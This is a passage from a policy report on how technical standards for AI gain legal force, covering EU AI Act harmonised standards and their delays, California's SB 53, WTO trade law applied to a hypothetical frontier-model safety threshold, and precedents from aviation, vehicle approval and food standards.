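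In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see the drafts for information and final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and publish it, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version.

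The shortcut saves months, but if a national body finds a mistake during the enquiry, the standard may still be published with it. That may be acceptable for a standard on record keeping, but it would be much less so for a safety threshold, because companies could rely on the faulty version as soon as the Commission cited it. CEN and CENELEC stress that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. Outside pressure for openness has continued. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the matter with the Commission, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

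Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) shows how far the main documents had come by 10 July 2026.

| Document | Subject | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Approved in the formal vote, awaiting publication |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In public enquiry until 30 July |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In public enquiry until 30 July |
| prEN 18288 | Taxonomy | In public enquiry until 16 July |
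| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | In public enquiry until 20 August |
| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Enquiry finished, comments under review before a new vote |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | With the Commission, enquiry expected in September |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | With the Commission, enquiry expected in September |

Only EN 18286 has since completed the route. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other requested standards were still in development that month. JTC 21's other published standards carry no presumption of conformity.

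CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as the first in support of the AI Act. The standard sets requirements for how AI providers in any sector define, run and maintain a quality management system. A provider that follows it can presume that its management system meets the Act's requirements, but must still show separately that its product is accurate, secure and under proper human oversight. The standard took almost three and a half years to get from the Commission's request to citation, even though ISO already had a well-known text on the subject.

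The delays also changed the law. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, and companies would have had to comply without knowing what the standards required. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would apply six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, and by a final date even if they were not (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*).

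Businesses mostly welcomed a delay but disagreed about its form. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the rules to wait for the standards. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's European branch preferred fixed dates. The consumer organisation BEUC worried about the delay itself, and several other civil society groups had opposed reopening the Act at all.

The legislators set fixed deadlines of 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of regulated products. Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* (2026) gives the original deadlines as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains the final text, dated 8 July. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus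 on AI* (2026).

Fixed dates were probably safer, since anyone who dislikes a duty has a reason to delay the standards committee if the duty begins only when the standard is ready. But even a law with fixed dates can come to depend on its standards, because legislators find it hard to enforce duties that companies say they don't know how to meet. A government that promised to base its frontier safety rules on a future international standard would face the same problem and have less control over the committee.

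### Frontier models under the AI Act

The high-risk standards barely address frontier models. M/593 excluded the AI Act's duties on general-purpose AI models, and the presumption described in the European Commission's revised request applies only to high-risk systems. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model will have to apply the standards to its tool, but they don't cover the duties of the underlying model's developer.

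Article 40 of the EU AI Act would allow the Commission to request the missing standard for general-purpose models. It requires the Commission to issue standardisation requests "without undue delay" for the high-risk requirements and, "as applicable", for the obligations on general-purpose models. If CEN and CENELEC wrote a standard for those obligations and the Commission cited it, a frontier developer that followed it would get the same presumption of conformity as a toymaker that follows a cited toy standard.

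In November 2025, *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission wanted to test the Code of Practice before starting work on standards. Companies might then have no legal certainty until at least 2030, and by then advances in AI or changes in the law could make the standards less relevant. The European Parliamentary Research Service found that, as of October 2026, the Commission had still not requested standards for general-purpose models.

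For now, the Code of Practice, which the Commission has endorsed, largely serves the purpose of a harmonised standard. Under Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, a provider may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. The Commission describes codes and harmonised standards as similar practical tools. But following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity, so a signatory has a recognised way to demonstrate compliance but still bears the burden of proof.

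This arrangement has a clear advantage over the high-risk regime because it is already in place. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and Hogan Lovells notes that the Omnibus left them unchanged. The EU postponed its high-risk rules, including those on recruitment software, because the standards were late, but it kept its rules on the most capable models in force without any standards. Having the Code ready in time made it easier to keep to the timetable.

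There is a reasonable case for waiting, because methods for testing dangerous capabilities are still changing. If CEN and CENELEC had started a standard in 2025, it might have required tests that experts had abandoned by the time it was published. A few years of experience with the Code could also show which of its measures are precise enough for a standard. The case for waiting is much stronger for evaluation thresholds than for incident reports or record keeping, for which the Commission could probably request a standard now.

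The drawback of waiting for a standard is that the Code has no established route to adoption in other countries. CEN and ISO can't put it to a parallel vote, and no national standards body has a duty to publish it. Other governments may copy it or accept compliance with it, but each would have to arrange that for itself. The wait could also be long. EUbusiness reports that the Commission estimates a European standard now takes six years on average, and that its proposed reform would cut this to four. Even if it took four years, a standard requested in early 2027 would not be ready until 2031.

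Other parts of the reform could help more. The Commission wants to rely more on technical specifications from outside the European standards bodies, under defined conditions, and to let other organisations contribute when work is urgent or highly specialised. Interim documents could also support conformity while the full standard is being prepared. If Parliament and the Council accept these changes, a testing method from a specialist group could gain some legal weight in Europe years before CEN and CENELEC finish a standard on it.

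### California's lighter reference

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, refers to standards without relying on any particular one. A large frontier developer must publish a frontier safety framework that describes, among other things, how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The developer can satisfy this requirement by honestly describing what it does.

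*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains the thinking behind the law. Developers have much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives public bodies the means to verify their claims. This is meant to produce evidence for later policy without fixing rules too early.

The reference to standards is weaker than Europe's in most respects. No authority checks whether a standard is strict enough, and following one gives the developer no presumption of conformity. A developer could name a lenient standard, or explain why none suits its models. But the state can seek penalties against a large developer that breaks its own framework. If the framework says the developer will run a particular international test before each release, the developer can be fined for not following that voluntary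 standard. The drawback is that this gives developers a reason to promise less.

California's approach works quickly. A new ISO standard becomes relevant without anyone having to request it, assess it against the law or cite it in an official journal. Developers have to consider it the next time they revise their frameworks, and journalists, customers and officials can ask why one company uses it and another doesn't. Other legislatures can also easily copy this kind of clause, because they don't need their own standards body or staff to review technical documents. Singer and colleagues report that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. A good international standard could give developers and officials in all three states a common point of comparison, even where a statute doesn't name it.

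Developers currently have few standards to incorporate on the most important questions, though. A developer can cite ISO/IEC 42001 for how it manages AI, and other standards for information security. But it has to describe its own methods for testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because SC 42 has not published a standard for such tests.

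## What trade law makes of an international standard

The EU and California each decide how much force a standard has at home, but trade law adds pressure from abroad. A member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) that regulates a product differently from an international standard may have to explain the difference to other governments and, if one of them complains, defend it before a panel. The main rules are in the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement). Only governments can bring a case, so a developer that wants to challenge a foreign safety rule has to persuade its own government to do so.

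### The duty to start from the standard

When a government needs a technical regulation and a relevant international standard exists or is nearly finished, Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement requires the government to use the standard, or its relevant parts, as a basis for the regulation. The exception is a standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve the government's legitimate objective, for instance because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems. The technological exception could matter a great deal for AI, because a test that works on today's models may not work on the next kind. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) reports that no WTO ruling had interpreted the technological exception by 2024.

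Under Article 2.5, WTO members must presume that a regulation does not create an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it meets two conditions. It must be in accordance with a relevant international standard, and it must pursue one of the objectives that the agreement names, such as national security or the protection of human health or safety. A rule against helping amateurs build biological weapons would easily meet the second condition, but a rule against biased hiring software might not, since the agreement does not name fundamental rights. A complaining government can rebut the presumption with evidence.

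Article 2.9 requires governments to notify others of a draft regulation that may significantly affect trade if the draft departs from the relevant international standard or if no such standard exists. The government must announce the draft while changes are still possible, explain its purpose, allow time for comments and take them into account. Where possible, it must also identify the parts that deviate from the standard. Article 2.10 lets a government act first and notify others immediately afterwards if it faces an urgent problem of safety, health or national security. The discovery of a dangerous capability in a model already on sale could qualify as such a problem.

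The agreement's code of good practice also requires standards bodies to use international standards as a basis for their national ones, with much the same exceptions. A body that adopts an international standard as "modified" therefore needs a reason under trade law as well as under ISO and IEC's guide.

The leading case on Article 2.4 is *EC–Sardines*, which the WTO's Appellate Body decided in 2002. A European regulation allowed only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, to be sold in tins as "sardines". Peru sold a related Pacific species. A standard from Codex, the international food standards body, let sellers call that species sardines if they added a qualifier, such as the country or species. Peru argued that Europe should have used the Codex standard, and won.

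The Appellate Body held that a standard cannot be the basis of a regulation that contradicts it. The European rule forbade a name that the standard permitted, so it was not based on the standard. The Appellate Body also held that the duty to base regulations on international standards covers regulations already in force, and that a standard can count even if the body that wrote it did not adopt it by consensus.

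The ruling favoured regulators on the burden of proof. The lower panel had required Europe to prove that the Codex standard was unsuitable, but the Appellate Body instead required Peru to prove that the standard was effective and appropriate. Peru succeeded because the evidence did not show that European consumers associated "sardines" with only one species. A government with better evidence for its rule might have kept it.

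### What counts as an international standard

The agreement does not list the bodies whose standards count. Its Annex 1 defines an international body as one open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. For other terms, it relies on an ISO/IEC guide from 1991, which defines an international standard as one that an international standards organisation has adopted and made available to the public. That could be a problem for tests of dangerous capabilities, because if the questions and marking scheme are in a restricted document, it is unclear whether they are part of the international standard.

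In November 2000 the TBT Committee, which includes all WTO members, agreed on six principles for developing international standards. WTO (2017) includes them in a compilation of the committee's decisions.

| Principle | What it asks of a standards body |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish the work programme and drafts, and leave time for comments |
| Openness | Admit the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, without discrimination, at every stage |
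| Impartiality and consensus | Favour no supplier, country or region, and try to reconcile conflicting views |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Meet real regulatory and market needs, and specify performance instead of design where possible |
| Coherence | Avoid duplicating the work of other international bodies |
| Development dimension | Help developing countries take part |

The principles gained legal weight in *US–Tuna II* (2012). Mexico argued that the American rules on which tuna could carry a "dolphin-safe" label should have used the definition from a regional dolphin conservation agreement, to which both countries belonged. The Appellate Body treated the committee's decision as an agreement among WTO members about what the treaty means, and applied the openness principle. New countries could join the dolphin agreement only if the existing parties agreed to invite them. The Appellate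 Body held that a body that admits members by invitation is open only if the invitation follows automatically once a country expresses interest. The dolphin definition was therefore not an international standard, and the United States had no duty to use it.

ISO, IEC and the ITU would probably pass this test, since they are open to the standards body or government of any WTO member. A small group of governments with leading AI companies would fail it unless others could join on request. (A later section covers whether a body run by the developers could pass.) SC 42 has few members from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia, as da Fonseca Azevedo points out. A government could cite this when arguing that a standard fell short on the development dimension, though *US–Tuna II* depended on who was allowed to join, not on who did.

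*Australia–Plain Packaging* concerned whether a document counted as a standard. Several tobacco-producing countries challenged Australia's requirement that cigarettes be sold in plain packs. Australia claimed the presumption under Article 2.5 because guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco convention recommended plain packaging. In 2018 the panel found that the guidelines were not a standard, partly because they did not set out product requirements "for common and repeated use". It also held that a government claiming the presumption must prove that every condition for it is met, and that Article 2.5 requires a closer match with the standard than Article 2.4 does. Australia still won because the complainants failed to show that plain packaging restricted trade more than necessary, and the Appellate Body upheld that result in 2020.

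Most international texts on AI are more like the tobacco guidelines than the Codex standard. The OECD's AI principles, for example, state aims such as safety and transparency, and a government could not easily check a product against them. A government that based its law on such principles could say it acted in line with international opinion, but it probably could not claim the presumption. It would need a document with requirements, such as a test and a threshold, to do that.

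### Models as goods or services

The TBT Agreement covers only goods, so a threshold matters under it only if the model is a good or part of one. A robot sold with a frontier model inside is clearly a good. If customers instead send questions to a model in a distant data centre, the company is most naturally supplying a service. WTO members have not agreed whether downloadable model weights are goods or services.

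Governments have mostly avoided saying whether their AI measures concern goods. When they notify a draft, they have to say which products it covers. The EU put its AI Act under "information technology", a category in a classification for standards. Kenya put its code of practice for AI under a customs heading for electrical machinery, as da Fonseca Azevedo reports. Neither choice settles whether the measure concerns goods, because a government may notify a measure without accepting that it had to. *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?* (Lachmann, 2025) reports that China once said it had notified a data regulation merely "to show good will".

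Even if the product is a good, the measure must also be a technical regulation. Under the test from *EC–Asbestos* and *EC–Sardines*, it must apply to an identifiable product, set out characteristics of that product, and be mandatory. A law that forbids the sale of models scoring above a threshold could meet all three conditions, because the amount of help a model gives is arguably one of its characteristics. A duty to protect the weights from theft or to report incidents is harder to fit within the test, because it governs the company's conduct and does not change the product.

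The agreement also covers processes and production methods related to a product's characteristics, but WTO members disagree about whether it covers methods that leave no trace in the product. In *EC–Seal Products* (2014), the Appellate Body required a sufficient connection between the method and the characteristics but declined to define that connection more precisely. It would have to do so to decide whether the agreement covers a rule on how a developer trains its models.

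A more recent panel, in *EU–Palm Oil (Malaysia)* (2024), took a broad view of technical regulations. The case concerned EU rules that limited which biofuels counted towards renewable energy targets. Although companies could still sell the other biofuels, the panel found that the rules effectively regulated the characteristics biofuels needed to qualify, and held that a product's quality can be one of its characteristics. It also read "procedure" broadly, so that conformity assessment includes verification, certification and auditing. By the panel's reasoning, a law that let government departments count only tested models towards a purchasing target might also be a technical regulation, provided the models were goods.

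Legal uncertainty would remain even with a broad reading. 고 (2026), a South Korean trade ministry official, argues in *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* that AI mixes goods with services and keeps changing, whereas the drafters of the TBT Agreement had static, tangible goods in mind. The European Parliament (2026) likewise described AI as reshaping EU trade across goods, services and data. A developer that offers one model through a robot, a download and a website could face different trade rules for each.

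The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) would cover the website, but it has no equivalent of Article 2.4 and gives international standards much less weight. In sectors that a government has opened to foreign suppliers, a panel judging certain technical requirements must take account of international standards that the government applies. This rule does little to constrain a government that applies none.

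The GATS restricts outright bans. In *US–Gambling* (2005), the Appellate Body treated American bans on remote gambling services as a quota of zero, in a sector the United States had opened. A country that banned a foreign AI service could face the same argument and would need one of the agreement's exceptions, such as those for protecting human life or public order. A safety test that every supplier had to pass would probably be easier to defend, because it regulates how companies supply the service and does not limit how many may do so.

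Digital trade agreements add cooperation and a few restrictions, but no general duty to adopt AI standards. According to da Fonseca Azevedo, five agreements had AI provisions by 2024. Most encourage governments to cooperate on trustworthy AI. The agreement between the United Kingdom and Singapore goes furthest and includes technical standards and joint testing. Some digital trade chapters also limit demands for source code. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars governments from requiring source code as a condition of sale, but lets a regulator demand it for a specific investigation. Such a clause might hinder a safety authority that wanted routine access to model weights before every release, depending on whether weights count as source code or an algorithm.

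Finally, a government could invoke national security. The TBT Agreement lists security among the legitimate objectives of a regulation, so the government can cite it under the agreement's own terms. Lachmann recounts that when India argued in the TBT Committee that a security measure was outside the agreement altogether, the United States pointed to this list. The WTO's general agreements on goods and on services also have security exceptions, which cover matters such as arms traffic and emergencies in international relations. In *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019), a panel ruled that it could check whether such an emergency existed. A peacetime rule against helping amateurs with biology might not qualify for these exceptions, even though its purpose obviously relates to security.

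### AI rules before the TBT Committee

Governments already use the agreement's committee to argue about AI rules, though lawyers may doubt that the agreement covers AI. Da Fonseca Azevedo searched WTO members' notifications by keyword, sorted them by hand, and counted about 500 measures on digital products notified by July 2024, including rules on software, connected devices and autonomous vehicles as well as AI.

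If a notification does not resolve a disagreement, another member can raise a specific trade concern, which puts the measure on the committee's agenda. Lachmann counted 47 concerns about the intangible features of digital products by summer 2025, more than half of them raised since 2020. China, the EU or the United States took part in all but one, and none of the 47 had become a formal dispute.

The EU notified its draft AI Act in November 2021. In March 2022, China raised a concern, asking the EU to narrow its definition of an AI system and drop the rule giving authorities access to source code. The EU replied that the definition had to be broad enough to last and took account of the OECD's. It also said that authorities had to give reasons for requesting source code and could do so only if they needed it to check a high-risk system. China later questioned the conformity assessment procedures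 and the size of the penalties.

The exchange seems to have changed little. Lachmann found that the EU explained its law but took almost no input from China, and thinks the Act is too important to the EU's self-image for a technical committee to alter it. Da Fonseca Azevedo thinks the committee's discussions raised important questions but stayed superficial. Raising a concern can still be useful to a government. Some concerns about China's cybersecurity rules have been on the agenda for years, with both sides repeating their statements, but China has had to keep justifying its rules in front of its trading partners.

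The EU did not reply that AI was outside the TBT Agreement. Earlier respondents had made this kind of objection, as South Korea did when it said that a standard for mobile internet software belonged under the services agreement. Lachmann finds that respondents have stopped doing so in recent digital cases. This change makes governments more likely to discuss frontier AI thresholds in the committee, but it would not bind a panel that had to decide whether a model counts as a good.

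The AI Act also shows how Article 2.4 could come up. The EU has cited its own quality management standard instead of relying on ISO/IEC 42001. A country whose companies hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates might complain that the EU should have used the international standard. The EU would have a good answer, because the Joint Research Centre has already objected that the ISO/IEC texts put the organisation's interests first. Under Article 2.4, that would make the international standard an inappropriate means for the EU's objective.

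### A complaint about a stricter threshold

Suppose ISO and IEC publish the hypothetical biological-weapons test as an international standard, with its threshold of 1.5 times the control group's score. Brazil considers this too lenient and forbids the sale of any product containing a frontier model that scores above 1.2, unless the developer has added filters and secured the weights. An American company sells a laboratory workstation with a model installed, and the model scores 1.3. The company has met the international standard but can't sell the workstation in Brazil without those safeguards.

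Before the law passes, Brazil has to give notice of the draft, point out that 1.2 differs from 1.5, and consider comments. The United States can ask for a justification and raise a trade concern in the committee. If that fails, it can request formal consultations and, normally after 60 days, a panel.

The panel would first decide whether the TBT Agreement applied. The workstation is a good, the rule is mandatory, and the model's score is arguably a characteristic of the product. If the company offered the same model only through a website, the United States would probably have to rely on the GATS, and it would lose most of its argument about the international standard.

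Next, the United States would have to show that the ISO/IEC document was a relevant international standard. This should be easy, because the document covers the same risk in the same kind of product, and both organisations have open membership.

The panel would then ask whether Brazil had used the standard as a basis. Brazil could say that it had copied the whole test, including the recruitment of volunteers and the marking scheme, and changed only the threshold. The United States would reply that the threshold determines which models a company can sell without extra safeguards, and that Brazil restricts a model that passes under the standard's threshold. *EC–Sardines* supports the United States here, since Europe also restricted something that the standard allowed. But a panel could reasonably see the test as the substance of the standard and the threshold as a choice for governments, especially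 if the text made that clear.

If Brazil lost this point, the case would depend on the exception. The United States would have to prove that a threshold of 1.5 was an effective and appropriate means of achieving Brazil's objective, so the description of that objective would be crucial. If the objective was to reduce the risk of a biological attack, the United States could argue that a threshold of 1.5 reduced it enough. If it was to prevent models from raising an amateur's score by more than a fifth, a standard that allows an increase of up to a half could not achieve it.

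Brazil would have a strong argument for the narrower description. The agreement's preamble recognises that a country may protect life and health "at the levels it considers appropriate", subject to conditions against discrimination and disguised protectionism. The panel in *US–COOL* (2011), a dispute over meat labels, also took the regulator's specific aim seriously. Mexico argued that the United States should have followed a Codex standard on country of origin. The panel found that labels based on the standard could not show shoppers where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered, which the United States wanted them to know. The complaint under Article 2.4 failed, although the United States lost the case on other grounds.

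Brazil would still have to defend the law under Article 2.2, which forbids technical regulations that restrict trade more than necessary. If it had used the international threshold, it could have claimed the presumption in its favour. Under the ordinary rules that apply instead, the United States would have to show that another measure, perhaps filters for all models and no test, would restrict trade less and protect Brazilians equally well. Article 2.2 requires the panel to consider the risks of not achieving the law's objective, and the risk of mass deaths should count heavily. Brazil could win without the presumption, as Australia did.

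Brazil's law would probably be most vulnerable to a claim of discrimination. If Brazil exempted a local developer, or chose 1.2 because the local model scored 1.1, the law would look like protectionism. A threshold with published reasons, applied to every model, would be much safer. Brazil should win this case if it had researched its threshold well, but it would have to pay lawyers and experts and face years of uncertainty. A smaller country might decide that the difference between 1.2 and 1.5 did not justify the expense and uncertainty.

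The outcome would also depend on who complained, because the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. The United States has blocked appointments to it, and it was still not functioning in late 2025, when Lachmann described how a losing government can "appeal into the void". While the appeal is pending, the other side can't get the WTO to enforce the panel's ruling. Brazil could appeal in this way if it lost to the United States.

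If Japan brought the same complaint, Brazil could not avoid a binding ruling so easily. Both countries belong to an interim arrangement, set up in 2020, whose members use arbitration for appeals against one another. The EU and China also belong, so a dispute between them over the AI Act could still end in a binding ruling. The United States does not belong, which weakens WTO enforcement in many of the disputes most likely to arise over frontier AI. Governments can still press one another in other ways, such as threatening tariffs.

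### Pressure in one direction

Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement applies "where technical regulations are required", and each government decides whether they are. A country with no law on frontier AI breaks no TBT rule by continuing without one, even if an excellent international standard is available. Once it regulates, it must base its rules on the standard or be ready to justify departing from it.

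In theory the duty also applies to a country that sets a weaker threshold than the standard, but it is hard to see who would complain. If Brazil chose 2 instead of 1.5, foreign developers would find it easier to sell there, and their governments would have no lost exports to complain about. Trade complaints come from exporters who face obstacles, so they tend to be about strict rules.

A weak international standard could therefore do harm. Suppose Brazil had adopted its threshold of 1.2 when no standard existed. If ISO and IEC later settled on 1.5, Brazil would then have to defend its law, because under *EC–Sardines* the duty to use international standards also applies to existing regulations. The duty also covers standards that are nearly finished, so Brazil could have to defend the law even before the standard was published. This gives companies that oppose strict rules a reason to support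 a lenient standard, and cautious governments a reason to oppose any standard until they know what it will contain.

The reply is that trade law leaves governments free to choose their own level of protection. The preamble supports this, the complainant bears the burden of proof, and under *US–COOL* a standard that can't achieve a regulator's aim does not bind that regulator. This is largely right about how a well-prepared case should end, but it explains less well how governments behave beforehand, when officials have to decide whether to risk a dispute with a larger trading partner over a threshold that few people understand.

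Under the same rules, a strong standard would help cautious governments. If the international threshold were 1.2, Brazil could copy it, skip the notification under Article 2.9 and claim the presumption in its favour. A country with no AI testing experts of its own could do the same. Any government challenging such a law would have to show that a threshold approved by an international committee was an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

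The drafters of a frontier standard could also reduce the harm from a lenient threshold by stating that it is a minimum and that governments may set stricter ones. Brazil could then argue that its threshold of 1.2 follows the standard. It might still lose the presumption under Article 2.5, which requires a closer match. Some countries would probably resist this wording in the committee, because developers are less likely to get a single rule if each government can set its own stricter threshold.

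## How safety rules spread in aviation, vehicles, food and banking

Trade law mainly affects governments that have already decided to regulate. In aviation, vehicles, food and banking, governments went further and set up permanent bodies to write common rules. OpenAI has cited aviation and financial stability as precedents for AI, but results in the four fields have been very uneven.

### Aviation and the right to differ

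An airliner registered in India can land in Paris without French engineers inspecting it first. The legal basis is the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which governments signed in Chicago in 1944. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 member states. ICAO adopts standards on subjects including airworthiness, pilots' licences and accident investigation.

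Article 33 of ICAO's convention requires each member to recognise another's airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. Article 38 allows a government to depart from a standard it finds impracticable or unsuitable, but the government must notify ICAO immediately, or within 60 days if it is not adopting an amendment. An ICAO standard therefore applies unless a country objects, whereas a member of ISO can ignore a standard without telling anyone.

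Letting countries differ from a standard is safe only if other countries hear about the differences, and often they have not. According to ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices* (2013), ICAO sometimes took an average of 22 months after an amendment took effect to publish the differences countries had reported. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* (covering 2022 to 2024) found that over 60% of audited countries had an effective system for identifying and reporting differences, but 80% still had trouble publishing the significant ones in the official manual that airlines and pilots consult.

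ICAO has audited governments since 1999 and had reached 187 by the end of 2024. The auditors use a list of 790 questions about a country's laws, inspectors and procedures, and the country's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. The average score for 159 countries rose from 62.47% in 2014 to 68.67% in 2024. Governments apparently find it easier to train inspectors than to get the problems they find fixed. The score for qualified technical staff rose by almost 15 points over the decade, while the score for resolving known safety problems rose only from 55.1% to 57.1%.

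Scores can also fall. Between one audit and the next, 50 countries gained an average of about 21 points and 39 lost an average of about 15. Niles's *Canada Barely Passes ICAO Audit* reports that Canada scored 95 in 2005 and 64 in a later audit. Canada's transport ministry replied that ICAO had found no significant safety concerns and that Canadian aviation was among the safest in the world. The score and the ministry could both be right, because ICAO audits regulators, not airlines, and a country with careful airlines can have a weak regulator for years before anyone is hurt.

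When countries accept another country's safety approvals, its regulator's mistakes can spread too. The United States has one of the world's most experienced aviation regulators, and other countries largely relied on its approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing employees had done part of the certification work on the regulator's behalf, and the regulator had not fully understood the software.

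Even so, flying is very safe. Airlines had four fatal accidents on 38 million flights in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. ICAO partly credits its audits for the long decline in fatal accidents, along with better technology and other measures, but nobody can say how much each contributed.

ICAO cannot ground an airline, but a country with a large market can deny it access. In May 2021 the American regulator judged that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet ICAO standards, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until September 2023. Mexico changed its aviation law in the meantime. It might have taken longer to respond to an audit finding alone. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports that auditors recorded 2,862 findings in 2025 and closed 985.

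### Two agreements for vehicles

Most vehicle rules outside North America come from a 1958 UN agreement. Each regulation under the agreement covers one subject, such as brakes or headlamps. A manufacturer submits a model to the approval authority in one country, and if the model passes, the other countries that apply the same regulation must accept the approval. Countries can choose which regulations to apply, and the ones they choose are binding. The EU repealed more than 50 of its own directives and used the UN regulations instead (European Commission, 2025).

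The United States never joined the 1958 agreement. In Europe an authority must approve a vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, while American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the government checks afterwards. Joining would have required the United States to accept foreign approvals of a kind that its own system does not issue. Federal law also requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm. But Australia belongs to the agreement and does not issue approvals either, so self-certification can't be the whole explanation. The United States probably also wanted to keep control of its own rules.

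A second agreement, from 1998, attracted the largest markets by requiring less of them. It gave the United States a way to take part, and China and Canada also belong to it. The agreement produces global technical regulations, which Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes as non-binding templates, and it does not provide for mutual recognition. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, each party is expected to start its domestic process for adopting all or part of a new regulation. A party that decides it can't gives the UN forum written reasons. Parties may also set stricter rules.

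The approval system's worst known failure involved diesel emissions. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million cars worldwide with software that recognised official tests and reduced emissions during them. European authorities had approved these cars under EU rules that also rely on mutual recognition, so one authority's approval allowed them to be sold across the European market. American regulators exposed the deception in 2015, after independent researchers measured emissions on the road. Because the test was precise and every laboratory could repeat it, Volkswagen's software could detect it more easily.

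### Approving a self-driving car without a fixed test

An automated driving system is harder to test than a headlamp because no list of manoeuvres covers everything it may meet on the road. The UN's vehicle forum still adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States all supported them, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

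The rules have a separate version for each agreement. The version under the 1998 agreement is complete, and each party now decides what to do with it. The version under the 1958 agreement, draft Regulation No. 185, is not yet final. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July that the draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object by the end of January 2027. A party can also agree to the regulation but decline to apply it from the start.

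Both versions replace the fixed test with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer first defines where and when the car may drive itself, for example on motorways in dry weather up to a set speed. It then lists the hazards it expects under those conditions and makes a claim about each, such as that the car will stop for debris in its lane. It supports each claim with track tests, road trials and simulations that it must show are credible. Overall, the car must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human.

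An authority or appointed assessor reviews the argument, audits how the manufacturer manages safety, and can ask for demonstrations or more tests. After the cars go on sale, the manufacturer must monitor them and report significant safety events. If cars start braking too late for debris, the manufacturer has to investigate, and its original claim is in doubt. Approval therefore depends less on a single good test performance.

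Sidley points out that the January draft contained no numerical performance limits. It stated that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" but gave no acceptable number of collisions per million kilometres. According to session reports reproduced with GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The guidance, which includes worked examples for assessors, was still a draft when the forum voted.

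Mutual recognition requires more trust under these rules than it does for headlamps. In January Switzerland's representative asked whether an authority that receives another country's approval would also have certain powers of approval authorities. The British representative replied that only the authority granting the approval would have them. The receiving country therefore relies on another country's judgement of an argument, and can't settle its doubts just by repeating a measurement.

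National rules are already adding detail to the global text. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China led the drafting of the core content. Two days after the vote, China said its own mandatory standard would build on the global text with more detailed requirements. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China published that standard on 30 July and that new vehicle types must meet it from July 2027. Before the vote, Sidley's lawyers thought the United States would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own regulations, though they expected it to influence American regulators and manufacturers.

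Getting three rival car industries to agree on what a manufacturer has to prove was still a considerable achievement. It took about a decade from the first discussions, and the companies wanted common rules. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that manufacturers feared other countries would block cars developed for one market.

### A food limit that split the world

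Codex, the food standards body from the sardines case, writes many of its standards as numbers, such as maximum residue limits, which cap how much of a veterinary drug may remain in meat. Codex standards are voluntary, but WTO rules on food safety give them weight in trade disputes. Codex does not audit countries. Importing countries inspect shipments themselves and decide what to do with the results.

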